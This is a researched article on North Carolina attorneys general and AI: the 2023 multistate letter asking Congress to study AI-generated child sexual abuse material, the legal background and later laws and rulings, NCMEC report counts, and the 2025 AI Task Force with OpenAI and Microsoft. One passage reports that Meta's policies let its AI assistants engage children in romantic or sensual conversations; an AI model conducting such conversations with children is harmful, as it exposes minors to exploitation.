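# North Carolina's attorneys general on AI: Josh Stein's 2023 letter and Jeff Jackson's task force

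## Josh Stein and the September 2023 letter to Congress

Josh Stein and Jeff Jackson, both Democrats, are the two most recent attorneys general of North Carolina. Each helped lead a joint effort by many states to address artificial intelligence. Stein held the office from 2017 until he became governor on January 1, 2025, as the North Carolina Governor's Office reported in *Josh Stein Sworn in as North Carolina's 76th Governor* (2025). Jackson, a former criminal prosecutor and a major in the Army National Guard, took the oath as attorney general the same day. The North Carolina Department of Justice published his statement in *Attorney General Jeff Jackson is Sworn in as North Carolina's Attorney General* (2025).

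In September 2023, Stein and three colleagues led a letter in which 54 attorneys general asked Congress to study child sexual abuse material (CSAM) made or altered with AI, and then to legislate against it. Two years later, Jackson and Utah's Republican attorney general formed an AI Task Force with AI companies.

### What the attorney general can and cannot do

A state attorney general is the state's chief legal officer, who can investigate and sue companies under state law but cannot make law. North Carolina's voters elect theirs every four years. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Duties & Responsibilities* lists the main work: the attorney general represents state agencies, gives legal opinions to the governor and the legislature, advises local prosecutors on request, handles every criminal appeal from the state's trial courts and may sue in the public interest. The attorney general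 generally cannot prosecute a crime unless the local district attorney asks, and has no authority over district attorneys, local police or courts.

The office has more power over businesses. Chapter 75 of the *NC General Statutes* outlaws unfair or deceptive acts in commerce. To enforce it, the attorney general can question a company's officers and employees under oath and demand its books and papers. The attorney general can also ask a judge to order compliance on pain of contempt. In court, the office can seek an injunction, refunds for customers and, where the defendant knowingly broke a statute, a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation.

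What counts as one violation is open to argument. The term has no definition in the act, according to the law firm Kelley Drye's *State AGs and Consumer Protection*, an account of a webinar with two of the office's lawyers. The sums can be large all the same: the office had sued the vaping company JUUL, alleging among other things that it aimed deceptive marketing at children, and settled for $40 million. It had only about 20 attorneys in its consumer division, though, and often joined other states' investigations to stretch them. (In 2024 the North Carolina General Assembly put one limit on joint work of this kind. The attorney general may no longer make an argument in another state's courts that would invalidate a North Carolina statute.)

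Little of this helps against CSAM. Making abuse images at home with free software is a criminal matter, which in North Carolina falls to district attorneys. If the criminal law has a gap, only a legislature can fill it, and an attorney general can only ask it to do so.

According to Kelley Drye, Stein's staff spoke of using the "power of the pen" on industry and Congress to protect children. One way to do this is a coalition letter, in which many attorneys general ask Congress or a company to act. Such a letter has no legal force of its own. The National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), the nonpartisan forum of state and territorial attorneys general, circulates these letters among its members. NAAG endorses legislation only when a bipartisan group of at least 36 attorneys general approves, so Congress can infer from its letterhead that a request has support well beyond one party.

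NAAG (2025) and NAAG (2026), two versions of the association's written rules, both require at least two Democratic and two Republican sponsors, who supply the draft and give their colleagues at least ten business days to sign. Under the 2026 version, any later change to the text, even a grammatical correction, voids every signature and restarts the process. If fewer than 36 states sign, NAAG returns the letter to its sponsors to send themselves. This process presumably favors requests that hardly anyone objects to, such as the one in the 2023 letter.

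### The attorneys general's argument

The National Association of Attorneys General sent the letter on September 5, 2023, to six House and Senate leaders from both parties. A week later Alan Wilson, South Carolina's Republican attorney general, forwarded a copy to Russell Fry, a congressman from his state (Wilson 2023), and it entered the record of a September 13 House hearing.

Congress was already working on AI that summer. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had organized three briefings for senators and was about to host Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and other executives, according to the Washington Examiner's *Attorneys general from all 50 states ask Congress to restrict AI child abuse material*. The attorneys general commended this work but wrote that much of the attention had gone to national security and education, while the exploitation of children through AI remained "underreported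 and understudied."

The attorneys general began with two dangers unrelated to CSAM. AI tools can search the internet for pictures of a person, including a child, and use them to work out where that person is or will be. The tools can also copy a voice from a short recording, which scammers had already done to fake kidnappings. The attorneys general wrote a sentence or two about each danger before turning to CSAM, which they called the most disturbing use.

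The attorneys general distinguished three kinds of material. Stein's office set them out most plainly, in the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Leads Bipartisan Coalition Urging Congress to Protect Children* (2023):

- images that alter the likeness of a real child who has never been physically abused, so that the child appears to be a victim;
- images that show a real victim of abuse in further abuse that did not take place;
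- images of a child who does not exist.

For the first two kinds, the attorneys general argued that making and circulating sexualized images of actual children threatens the physical, psychological and emotional wellbeing of the children and their parents, whether or not anyone ever touched the child. By this reasoning, a child whose only connection with the offender is a photograph on social media can still be a victim. Wilson made the same point to the Associated Press, and WRAL TechWire carried his remark that such children are "being defamed and certainly their image is being exploited."

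Images of a child who does not exist are harder to argue about because there may be no identifiable victim, but the attorneys general gave four reasons for concern. The images often derive from pictures of real abused children. Even when they do not, they often resemble real children, who may be harmed as a result. Images that resemble nobody still support the market for CSAM by normalizing abuse and "stoking the appetites" of people who sexualize children. The images are also quick and easy to make with widely available tools.

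The first two reasons depend on harm to real children, so they cover only some of the images. The fourth, scale, would make any harm worse but does not show that there is one. Of the four, only the market argument could show that an image with no link to any real child causes harm. To support it, the attorneys general cited two British news stories, one about an illegal trade in AI-made images and one about the first such images confirmed by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity. Such stories can show that a market exists, but not whether AI images lead more people to abuse children, and the letter cited no research on that question.

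Investigators who believe in the link tend to argue from their cases. Kevin Atkins, who commanded South Carolina's task force on internet crimes against children, said in the Carolina News and Reporter article *As AI threatens to create new child porn market, SC legislators have yet to discuss* that more than half of the people his team dealt with had offended against children. That figure describes people who had already come to the attention of the police, and it cannot show what the images caused.

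The 54 attorneys general wrote that AI was opening "a new frontier for abuse" that made prosecution more difficult, but they did not explain how. The rest of the letter suggests two reasons. Many of the tools are open-source, so anyone can download and run a copy without a company supervising its use. Existing restrictions on CSAM also did not explicitly mention AI-made images, which let defendants argue that the restrictions did not apply. Wilson was more direct with the Associated Press, saying that "our laws may not address the virtual nature of that" because the child in the picture "wasn't actually exploited."

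Press reports from around the same time described practical difficulties. Atkins expected that investigators trying to identify victims would spend "a lot of time tracking down people that don't exist." The Washington Examiner reported that newly generated images confuse the tracking software that the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children uses. Both reports support the claim about prosecution better than anything in the letter does. The letter's footnotes almost all cite news stories, and none mentions a prosecution that AI had complicated.

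### The two requests

The attorneys general asked Congress to take two steps, in order. The first was to set up an expert commission to study how people can use AI to exploit children and to propose ways to deter and address that exploitation. They wanted the commission to work continuously because the technology was changing so fast, and to deal only with children because the federal bodies already looking at AI had broader concerns. They left its membership, budget, powers and deadlines to Congress.

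The attorneys general asked Congress to legislate after considering the commission's recommendations. The only measure they named was "expanding existing restrictions on CSAM to explicitly cover AI-generated CSAM," so that prosecutors would have the tools they needed. The word "explicitly" leaves open the possibility that current law already covers some of these images, but the attorneys general wanted Congress to remove any doubt. They identified no statute to amend and proposed no wording. They also did not discuss whether a ban on images of nonexistent children would survive a court challenge, a problem that later laws and rulings had to address.

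The order of the letter's requests does not quite match its urgent tone. The letter closes by declaring "a race against time" and warning that "the proverbial walls of the city have already been breached." Yet as written, the change to criminal law would wait for a commission that did not exist. The Oregon Department of Justice's *AG Rosenblum to Congress* (2023) fairly describes the plan as two steps, study and then legislation. A request for study is easier for 54 offices to sign than the text of a criminal statute, which may be why it came first.

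The attorneys general named a remedy aimed at offenders and said little about AI developers. They did not ask Congress to make companies test their image generators, filter their training data or report misuse, although a commission could have proposed such measures.

Stein's public comments were brief and general. "We cannot afford to let our laws lag behind technology," he said in his office's release, adding that he was pleased to lead the coalition with his colleagues. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, gave a more specific motive in his office's *Tennessee Attorney General Urges Congress to Study AI and Its Harmful Effects on Children*. He said that officials had not been vigilant enough about social media, that a generation of children was suffering as a result, and that officials must not repeat the mistake.

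Wilson did not want to rely on Congress alone and encouraged other attorneys general to look for gaps in their own states' laws. In Wilson's home state of South Carolina, Brad Hutto, a Democratic state senator on the joint committee on children, told the Carolina News and Reporter that lawmakers were unlikely to take up an AI bill "until something bad happens."

### Why 54, and why some offices counted fewer

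The 54 signatories were the attorneys general of all 50 states, the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico, the U.S. Virgin Islands and the Northern Mariana Islands. State AG Report counted them as 50 states, D.C. and three territories, while the South Carolina Attorney General's Office, in *Attorney General Alan Wilson urges Congress to study AI* (2023), treated the District as a territory and wrote of "50 states and 4 territories." Guam and American Samoa did not sign.

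Lower figures also circulated. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Attorney General Kaul Urges Congress to Study AI and Its Harmful Effects on Children* (2023) refers to a "51-state and territory coalition" but lists 54 jurisdictions. NAAG's (2023) page for the letter gives 54 in its text but 52 in its web address. Nobody seems to have explained the discrepancy publicly. Most likely, staff prepared these pages while signatures were still arriving and did not update every number.

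The signers held an unusually wide range of political views. They included Letitia James of New York and Kris Kobach of Kansas, who agree on very little, and Sean Reyes of Utah, whose successor, Derek Brown, later became Jackson's partner in the task force.

### Who led it

The letter's four leaders were formally equal. Its text names the attorneys general of Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina and Oregon as co-sponsors, and NAAG listed the same four as lead states, in alphabetical order. Two were Democrats, Stein and Oregon's Ellen Rosenblum, and two were Republicans, Wilson and Mississippi's Lynn Fitch. This split matches NAAG's later rules, which require two leaders from each party, and it probably explains why the letter had four. Stein was also NAAG's immediate past president, and Rosenblum was its president-elect.

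The offices' own announcements were less even-handed. Stein's staff wrote that he "led a bipartisan coalition of 54 attorneys general" and listed the other three states at the end of the paragraph. Wilson's staff wrote that he led the letter "with three other cosponsors." Rosenblum's staff described her as "leading a bipartisan effort." The most accurate description came from the Salisbury Post, a North Carolina newspaper, in an article titled *NC Attorney General one of four AGs to initiate request Congress study AI* (2023).

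National coverage gave Wilson more credit than Stein. Axios' *Attorneys general* (2023) said he "spearheaded the letter," and the Washington Examiner described the coalition as "led by" him. The Associated Press story, which ran in West Hawaii Today as *Prosecutors in all 50 states urge Congress to strengthen tools*, credited him with the effort to sign up all the states. WRAL TechWire, writing for Raleigh readers, named Stein in its opening line and described Wilson only as helping to lead that effort. Wilson had given the Associated Press an interview the week before, and reporters tend to credit the person they have spoken to, so the coverage alone is weak evidence of who led the effort.

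Wisconsin's release is stronger evidence. Its attorney general, Josh Kaul, is a Democrat with no reason to promote a Republican from another state, but his office called the letter "the South Carolina led letter," with the other three as co-sponsors. The release is not wholly independent, because its sentence introducing the three kinds of CSAM matches the one in Wilson's release word for word, including a grammatical error. Wisconsin's staff were probably working from text that South Carolina had circulated. But an office that supplies its colleagues with a model press release is usually the one running the effort. Wilson's office probably did most of the organizing, and Stein was a full co-sponsor but not the letter's sole leader.

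The offices of Stein, Wilson and Rosenblum did not say in their announcements who drafted the letter, and neither did NAAG. If the rule that sponsors supply the draft already applied in 2023, the text came from one or more of the four lead offices. Whoever compiled the footnotes last checked the sources on July 17 and 18, seven weeks before the letter went out.

In June 2024, 44 attorneys general wrote to Congress again, this time to endorse a bill that would create the commission. Claims about who led the letter again conflicted. Stein's office said he led it, in a statement in NC Political News' *AG Stein Leads 44 States Urging Congress to Protect Kids*, while the South Carolina Attorney General's Office credited Wilson in *Attorney General Alan Wilson leads endorsement* (2024).

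## What came of the letter's requests

On April 15, 2024, seven months after the letter, Nick Langworthy, a Republican congressman from New York, introduced a bill to create the commission the letter had requested, the *Child Exploitation and Artificial Intelligence Expert Commission Act of 2024*. It went to the House Judiciary Committee, and LegiPlex's *Us Congress House Bill HB8005* (2024) lists no later step. Attorneys general from 44 jurisdictions endorsed the bill that June, but it did not advance, and it lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

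Langworthy's commission would have been weaker than the one in the letter, which was to work continuously. It would have had two years to write a final report and would have closed 60 days after delivering it. Its 13 members, seven of them chosen by the Speaker of the House, would have served without pay. None could hold a government job, which ruled out every serving prosecutor. They could hold hearings and obtain data from federal agencies, but the bill gave them no power to subpoena documents or testimony, so an AI company could have refused to provide either. Their most useful work might have been identifying any "statutory language, constitutional provision, or court decision" that impeded prosecutions. They could also recommend amending the Constitution.

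This bill has the clearest link to the letter of anything that followed it. Its proposal matches the attorneys general's own, and one of its original sponsors was Russell Fry, the congressman to whom Wilson had forwarded the letter. Two North Carolina Democrats, Don Davis and Alma Adams, were also original sponsors. The Augusta Free Press' *Virginia Rep. Spanberger backs legislation to prevent AI-generated child sexual abuse material* mentioned the letter as background to the bill. It seems likely that Langworthy took the idea from the attorneys general, though none of this proves it.

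### Real children and imaginary ones

The other request was to expand the CSAM laws to explicitly cover AI-made images. How much Congress can do about these images depends on whether they show a real child.

A student can use software to turn a classmate's photograph into a sexually explicit image. *The First Amendment and Child Exploitation* (Jason, 2025) recounts how explicit images of girls as young as fourteen brought national attention to Westfield High School in New Jersey in October 2023. Federal law had covered such altered images since 1996, whatever tool the offender used.

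That ban has a fairly firm constitutional basis. In *New York v. Ferber* (1982), the Supreme Court placed CSAM outside the protection of the First Amendment because producing it requires abusing children, circulating it prolongs the harm to them, and selling it pays for more. In *Osborne v. Ohio* (1990), the Court relied on the same interest in protecting victims when it let states punish people for keeping CSAM at home. Altering a photograph of a child may involve no physical abuse, but the child is still a victim. The Court has said that such images "implicate the interests of real children" and are closer to the material in *Ferber*, though it did not rule on them because nobody in the case before it had challenged the ban. Jason would base the ban on the child's human dignity.

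Image generators can produce sexually explicit pictures of children who do not exist. Congress also tried to ban such pictures in 1996, by outlawing any image that "appears to be" of a minor in sexually explicit conduct. The Supreme Court struck down that provision in *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002). The Court reasoned that *Ferber* did not apply because no child had suffered in the making of the image, and that the ban was not limited to obscene material, which the government may restrict on other grounds.

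The Court also rejected the government's four other reasons for the ban. The government argued that offenders might use the images to seduce children, but it cannot keep material from adults because a child might see it. It argued that the images might stimulate pedophiles' desires, but it had shown only a remote connection between the images and any abuse. It argued that the images might sustain the market for real CSAM, but the Court thought it more plausible that convincing fakes would replace real images, since few producers would risk prison for something they could safely imitate. Finally, it argued that fakes might make real CSAM harder to prosecute, but the government may not suppress lawful speech in order to suppress unlawful speech.

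The attorneys general made close relatives of the last three arguments in 2023, two decades after the Court had rejected them.

In 2003, Congress passed a narrower law, Section 1466A of the federal criminal code, which bans obscene depictions of minors in sexually explicit conduct. It covers drawings and computer-generated images, and it explicitly does not require that the minor exist. To find a work obscene, a jury must decide that it appeals to a prurient interest by community standards, shows sexual conduct in a patently offensive way, and lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value.

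When the 54 attorneys general wrote to Congress, federal law already covered all three kinds of image they described, though it covered the third kind only if the image was obscene. Courts have applied the 2003 law to pictures far less realistic than those AI models can make. In *United States v. Eddie Seaton*, the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Seaton's conviction in 2025 for receiving obscene anime images. The judges reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect obscenity, whether the children in it are real or fictional. In March 2026, Seaton's lawyers, Hall and Carpenter, asked the Supreme Court to review the case (*Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, 2026).

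### United States v. Anderegg

The Seventh Circuit, which covers Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, may well have been the first appeals court to consider how these rules apply to images from a modern generator when it decided *United States v. Anderegg* on August 25, 2026. LAW.co's *United States v. Steven Anderegg* (2026) gives the full opinion.

The case began a month after the letter, in October 2023, when Meta reported that an Instagram user had sent what looked like AI-made CSAM to a minor. Investigators traced the account to Steven Anderegg, a software engineer with a background in AI. The government alleges that he ran Stable Diffusion, a free image generator, on his laptop, added components that let it depict genitals, and made hundreds of images of young children. The government concedes that none of the images shows a real child or can be linked to one. Prosecutors charged him under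 Section 1466A with producing, distributing and possessing obscene images, and separately with transferring such material to someone under 16.

The trial judge dismissed only the possession charge, and the Seventh Circuit agreed. Both relied on *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may ban the sale of obscenity but may not punish a person merely for having it at home. The government argued that *Stanley* did not apply because Anderegg's computer and software had crossed state lines, but the judges replied that the films in *Stanley* almost certainly had too. The government also argued that *Stanley* protected only obscenity involving adults. The judges answered that the ruling depended on where the films were kept, not on what they showed.

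That left *Osborne*, under which the state may ban possessing child sexual abuse images at home to protect real victims. The government argued that AI-made images endanger real children through grooming, the normalization of abuse, the market for such images and the difficulty of telling fakes from photographs. The Supreme Court had rejected each of these arguments in 2002. It had left open whether the government could show a "significantly stronger, more direct connection" between such images and abuse, but the Seventh Circuit found that the government had only restated its old case. The judges looked at some of the research themselves and found it inconclusive.

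The judges expressed "some misgivings" about applying a 2002 decision to current technology, and two of the three joined a concurrence asking the Supreme Court for guidance. In that concurrence, Judge Lee raised an argument the government had not made. Researchers found hundreds of CSAM images in a major dataset used to train image generators. If demand for AI-made images creates demand for real ones to train on, then real children are harmed, and *Osborne* might apply. This resembles the attorneys general's first reason for concern, that the images often derive from pictures of abused children, which is probably their best one. But Lee wrote that the record was too thin to decide the question.

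The ruling covers only possession at home of images that involve no real child, and the charges of production, distribution and transfer stand. But it shows a limit to what the letter could have achieved. Adding "AI-generated" to a statute would not have saved the possession charge, because the obstacle is the Constitution.

### The Take It Down Act

Congress did pass one relevant law, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed on May 19, 2025. It deals with nonconsensual intimate imagery, meaning sexual images of a real person made or shared without that person's consent, and covers adults as well as children.

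The act makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish such an image online or to threaten to do so. AI-made images count if a reasonable person could not tell them from real ones. If the person shown is a minor, prosecutors must prove an intent to humiliate or harass the child or to arouse someone. The maximum sentence for publishing an image of a minor is three years, compared with two for an image of an adult. Because the act covers nudity as well as sexual conduct, it can apply to images of children that do not meet the federal definition of CSAM.

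Platforms had a year to prepare. Since May 19, 2026, websites and apps that host users' posts have had to give people a way to report these images, remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this part. (The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, or NCMEC, runs an older service that is also called Take It Down, in which platforms take part voluntarily.)

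The act only partly answers the letter. It helps a child whose photograph someone has altered and posted, and gives that child a right to have the image removed, which the attorneys general had not asked for. It does not cover images of children who do not exist, or punish anyone for making or keeping an image. There is also little reason to credit the letter for the act. The UNC School of Government's *Artificial Intelligence, Government, and the Law* describes AI-made CSAM and deepfake pornography as a rare subject on which both parties could act, in Congress and in the states, so many other people were also pressing for action.

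### North Carolina's own law

North Carolina law had a wider gap than federal law. In 2017 the state's Supreme Court held in *State v. Fletcher* that digitally altering an image to make a child appear to be engaged in sexual activity was not first-degree sexual exploitation of a minor. Hyde explains in *Prosecuting the Simulacrum*, a legal analysis from the University of North Carolina, that the state had to show that a real minor had engaged in real sexual activity.

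House Bill 591 changed this for offenses committed on or after December 1, 2024. The state's exploitation laws now expressly cover images made or modified with AI, which is close to what the attorneys general wanted from Congress. Ryan (2024), in *House Bill 591*, the legislative staff's summary, sets out the new offenses:

| Conduct | Offense level |
|---|---|
| Creating an image for sale that appears to show an identifiable minor in sexual activity | Class D felony |
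| Distributing or receiving such an image | Class E felony |
| Possessing such an image | Class H felony |
| Producing, distributing or receiving an obscene image of a minor, real or not | Class E felony |
| Possessing an obscene image of a minor, real or not | Class H felony |

The act also created a crime of sexual extortion and extended the state's law on disclosing private images to cover realistic AI-generated ones, whatever the victim's age.

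Hyde expected the provisions on identifiable minors to survive a First Amendment challenge, though he noted that proving a child's age may be hard if nobody knows who the child is. He was more doubtful about the last offense in the table, because of *Stanley*, and advised prosecutors who could prove that a child was real to charge exploitation instead. The Seventh Circuit's decision in *Anderegg* has since borne out his doubt. It does not bind courts in North Carolina, but it is directly on point, and a defendant there could now cite it.

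Stein had a part in this law. The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Josh Stein Statement on Legislation to Modernize Sex Crimes Laws* (2024) quotes him as "proud to have helped draft and champion this bill" and also thanks three legislators, the State Bureau of Investigation and the Conference of District Attorneys. He was running for governor at the time and had good reason to claim credit, but his claim is specific and he shared the credit with people who could have contradicted him.

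The letter's role is much less clear. According to BillSponsor's *North Carolina House Bill 591*, the bill dates from April 10, 2023, five months before the letter. Ted Davis, a Republican, sponsored it in the House, and both chambers passed the final version unanimously. The AI provisions may have been added later, and the letter may have contributed to them. Still, the office's help with drafting is a more direct cause than a request to Congress, and Stein could have given that help without signing the letter.

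### Counting the reports

NCMEC runs the CyberTipline, to which US companies must report CSAM they become aware of. Its yearly counts of reports linked to generative AI are the usual evidence that the problem has grown. NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)* gives 4,700 for 2023, 67,000 for 2024 and more than 400,000 for 2025.

The last of these figures used to be much higher. NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (March 2026) put the 2025 total at 1.5 million, of which 1.1 million came from Amazon's AI division and contained nothing that investigators could act on. Amazon had been scanning material from the public web before training its models on it, and had reported every possible match with known CSAM. When people reviewed the matches, they found that 99.6% were false. Amazon withdrew 1,093,671 reports and stood by 4,376. The withdrawal probably explains the drop in NCMEC's total.

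Here is how NCMEC breaks down the 2025 reports that remain:

| What the report described | Number |
|---|---|
| A user generating or possessing AI-made CSAM | 7,000+ |
| A user trying to generate it by uploading a file with a text prompt | 30,000+ |
| A user putting a CSAM file into an AI tool without a prompt | 145,000+ |
| CSAM that a company found in training data | 12,000+ |
| Other uses, such as exploitation through chat | 3,000+ |
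| A link to AI, but too little information to say what kind | 200,000+ |

About half of the reports don't show how AI was involved, and only the first row clearly matches what the attorneys general wrote to Congress about. In *Letter to NCMEC about AI-CSAM Report Statistics*, Stanford researcher Riana Pfefferkorn traced the confusion to the reporting form, where a company can tick the same "Generative AI" box for a new AI-made image, an old photograph in a training set or a typed request that produced nothing. The press had said 380,000 of Amazon's reports were about AI-made images when none were, and the announcement of a Senate bill had repeated the error.

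The trend should also be read with caution because NCMEC added the option to flag AI-made files only in October 2023, so the count for that year is probably too low. Amazon's AI division filed 30,759 reports in 2024. If those were also matches from training data, such matches could make up nearly half of that year's total. The figures don't measure crime in the United States either, since 77% of all CyberTipline reports in 2025 concerned users abroad, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report*.

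Companies also undercount AI-generated material. Between 2023 and 2025, NCMEC's staff identified more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that submitted files had labeled only about 11,000. NCMEC also knows of more than 275 children whom offenders victimized with AI-made CSAM in 2024 and 2025. These counts measure actual images and victims better than the number of reports does, though they include only what someone noticed and passed on.

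Analysts at Britain's Internet Watch Foundation found 6,310 AI-made child sexual abuse images in the first half of 2026, compared with 4,512 in all of 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026).

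## Jeff Jackson, Derek Brown and the AI Task Force of November 2025

By May 2025, a few months into Jackson's term, Congress was considering a ten-year moratorium on states enforcing their AI laws, which Republicans had put in their large package of tax and spending cuts. Senators who favored it argued that only the federal government should regulate AI, according to News From The States. When federal law overrides state law, which lawyers call preemption, a federal standard often replaces the state ones, but Congress had no general AI law.

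Forty attorneys general, including Jackson and Utah's Derek Brown, wrote to congressional leaders through NAAG to oppose the moratorium, which Brown's own party had proposed. They warned that it would affect hundreds of existing and pending laws and would be "wholly destructive of reasonable state efforts to prevent known harms" (PYMNTS, *State AGs Form Bipartisan Task Force To Support Guardrails Around AI*, 2026).

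The Senate voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium, which suggests that most of its supporters had abandoned it by then. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* noted that state lawmakers from both parties had also campaigned against it. It is hard to say how much the attorneys general's letter mattered.

### The August letters

On August 25, a group of 44 attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google, Apple, xAI and other firms about chatbots and children. They were reacting to the revelation that Meta's policies let its AI assistants "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual." They urged companies with public AI tools to revise their policies to protect children.

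Jackson co-led this letter, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Continues Efforts to Protect Children from Deepfake Pornography* (2025). In *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them*, Moore (2026) names the other leading states as South Carolina and Tennessee, which had Republican attorneys general, and Illinois, which had a Democratic one. Two Republicans and two Democrats also led the 2023 letter to Congress.

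The next day, 47 attorneys general wrote to search engines, banks and payment platforms about deepfake nonconsensual intimate imagery. Jackson signed the letter but did not lead the effort. The group wanted search engines to display warnings and steer users away from the material. It wanted payment companies to identify people who buy or sell the images, or the tools for making them, and stop serving those people.

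These letters had no more legal force than the 2023 letter. But a company can change its chatbot without waiting for a commission or an act of Congress, and it knows that any of the 44 attorneys general could investigate if it ignores them.

### The launch

OpenAI and Microsoft both received the chatbot letter. On November 13, less than three months later, Jackson and Brown announced a new AI Task Force with the two companies as partners.

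The North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorneys General Jeff Jackson and Derek Brown Launch Nationwide Bipartisan AI Task* (2025) gives the task force three aims:

- to identify emerging problems with AI, with help from law enforcement, experts and "stakeholders," so that attorneys general are ready for them;
- to develop basic safeguards that AI developers should follow, especially to protect children;
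- to create a standing forum where attorneys general can follow developments in AI and coordinate their responses.

Only the safeguards would call for action by the companies. The announcement gave no examples of safeguards, no procedure for agreeing on them and no deadline.

Jackson justified the task force by saying that Congress had not put basic protections in place and "we can't wait." In the Utah Attorney General's version of the announcement, Brown spoke of freedom from "manipulation or exploitation by powerful technologies" and of stopping abuses before they happen. In a joint video, Jackson mentioned deepfakes and cloned voices that trick people into handing over money or private information, according to Deseret News.

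The companies' statements were warm and vague. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, said that attorneys general "have a key role in making sure this technology earns people's trust." Kia Floyd, who manages Microsoft's relations with state governments, wrote about working together to "understand and mitigate unintended consequences." Neither promised that their company would adopt the safeguards the task force produced.

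Jackson and Brown expected other state regulators and AI companies to join the task force, according to Duffy's CNN report on the launch, *OpenAI and Microsoft team up with state law enforcers on AI safety*. The Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force*, the project's official web page, calls it a "multi-sector effort" but names no one but the two co-chairs.

The Attorney General Alliance (AGA), which facilitates the task force, is a nonprofit separate from NAAG. It began as the Conference of Western Attorneys General, which dealt largely with regional matters such as water, and became a national organization in 2019. NAAG has rules for approving a letter, but the AGA's page does not explain who would have to approve a safeguard or whether the companies would have a vote.

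That could matter because the two founding companies disagreed about at least one thing a safeguard might cover. A month before the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said its protections for children would let it "treat adults like adults," including allowing verified adults to have erotic conversations with its chatbot. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, then told CNN that Microsoft would not allow such conversations for anyone. He wanted an AI that parents could trust without a separate version for children. A safeguard that both companies had to accept could hardly do more than keep erotic conversations away from minors, which both already said they wanted.

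### Would the safeguards bind anyone?

Jackson told CNN that he was not hopeful about Congress. He said it had done nothing about social media or internet privacy, "not even for kids," and had come close to "handcuffing states" on AI. He still wanted federal legislation, but he said Congress had "left a vacuum" and thought it made sense for attorneys general to try to fill it.

But Duffy pointed out that anything the task force produced would technically be voluntary, so a developer could ignore it without breaking any rule. State legislatures can pass binding laws, and many were already doing so. Moore cites a count of around 100 state AI measures in 2025. California's governor had signed one of the strongest, SB 53, less than two months before the task force launched. It requires large developers of the most advanced models to document how they manage safety and to report critical incidents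 within 15 days, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Jackson answered that the people in the room could sue. He distinguished the task force from "a group of think tanks coming together" to write principles. According to Duffy, regular contact could make it easier for attorneys general to take joint legal action if companies harmed consumers. This is reasonable, given how few consumer lawyers Jackson's office has. The law firm Kelley Drye's *State Attorneys General Announce AI Task Force* predicted that states would find creative ways to use their existing laws against unfair and deceptive practices, and advised any company using AI to keep watch.

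Those laws could also give a voluntary safeguard some force, because an attorney general could argue that a company had deceived its customers if it told the public that it followed the safeguard and did not. Zweifel-Keegan reported in *A view from DC* that eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, partly over its marketing of ChatGPT as safe. Those suits did not depend on a task force safeguard. The argument would work best against companies that had made a clear public promise, and would be harder to use against a company that stayed out of the task force or joined and promised nothing.

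So the forum may have been more useful to the attorneys general than the safeguards. But attorneys general can coordinate lawsuits without OpenAI and Microsoft, and have done so since they joined forces against the tobacco industry in the 1990s. The argument about joint action is therefore a good defense of having a forum but a weaker defense of including the companies.

### The companies' part in writing the rules

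Few people seem to have criticized the task force by name. Four days after the launch, someone posted a petition titled *Don't Let Big Tech Dominate AI Oversight in Utah*, which drew about ten signatures. The signers objected that companies "with a vested interest in the outcome" were shaping the project, and that no public record showed that child safety experts, civil rights leaders or privacy advocates took part in its decisions. They asked Brown to make such people full members with a say in the rules, not just consultants.

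The only other named critic is someone called Dahbura, who reportedly compared including developers to "a fox convention in the hen house." The remark appears in *openai, microsoft and google Updates*, a news roundup that an AI system wrote with little or no human editing, so the wording may not be reliable.

The objection is serious, though ten signatures and a secondhand quip are not much opposition. Companies that help write a standard can steer it toward what they already do. They can also cite their cooperation when they argue against stricter laws, even if the standard is weak.

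OpenAI, along with Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, had called for national AI standards in place of 50 sets of state rules. Later in November, President Trump asked Congress to block state AI laws through the annual defense bill. The attorneys general of 35 states and the District of Columbia wrote to oppose the idea, warning of "disastrous consequences" if Congress blocked state laws without setting national standards. New York's Letitia James led the letter with Jackson, Brown and New Hampshire's attorney general. Jackson and Brown were therefore defending the states' power to regulate AI in the same month that they partnered with OpenAI.

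Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further than the company's public position. Moore reports that Brockman and his wife gave $25 million to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that campaigns for federal preemption of state AI laws. (A few OpenAI employees gave $245,000 to a group on the other side.)

There is also a decent case for including developers on the task force. They know what their models can do and which protections are practical, and because the safeguards are voluntary, someone has to persuade the companies to use them. The August letter suggests that attorneys general can work with a company and still put pressure on it. Jackson was clearly willing to take technology companies to court, since his office was already suing TikTok over the app's effects on children.

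None of this meets the petition's request, however. The announcement included a promise to consult experts and stakeholders, who could include child safety and privacy groups, but it named OpenAI and Microsoft and none of those groups. Adding a few of them as full members would have taken little effort and made the safeguards more credible.

### The AGA and its sponsors

Most of the criticism that bears on the task force predates it and concerns the AGA. Axios' *State AGs' corporate cash cow* (2022) reported that companies were paying the group tens of thousands of dollars for access to officials who might one day investigate them. The fullest accounts, from the Associated Press in August 2024 and CNN in March 2025, do not name OpenAI or Microsoft as a sponsor.

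The AGA took in nearly $27 million in sponsorships between 2019 and 2023, according to CNN. States also pay dues of $18,000 a year, according to *How Taxpayers Bankroll Luxury Travel for State AGs and Family Members* (Lucas, 2025). The group spent about $10 million in the year to June 2023, more than $6 million of it on travel, conferences, meetings and events.

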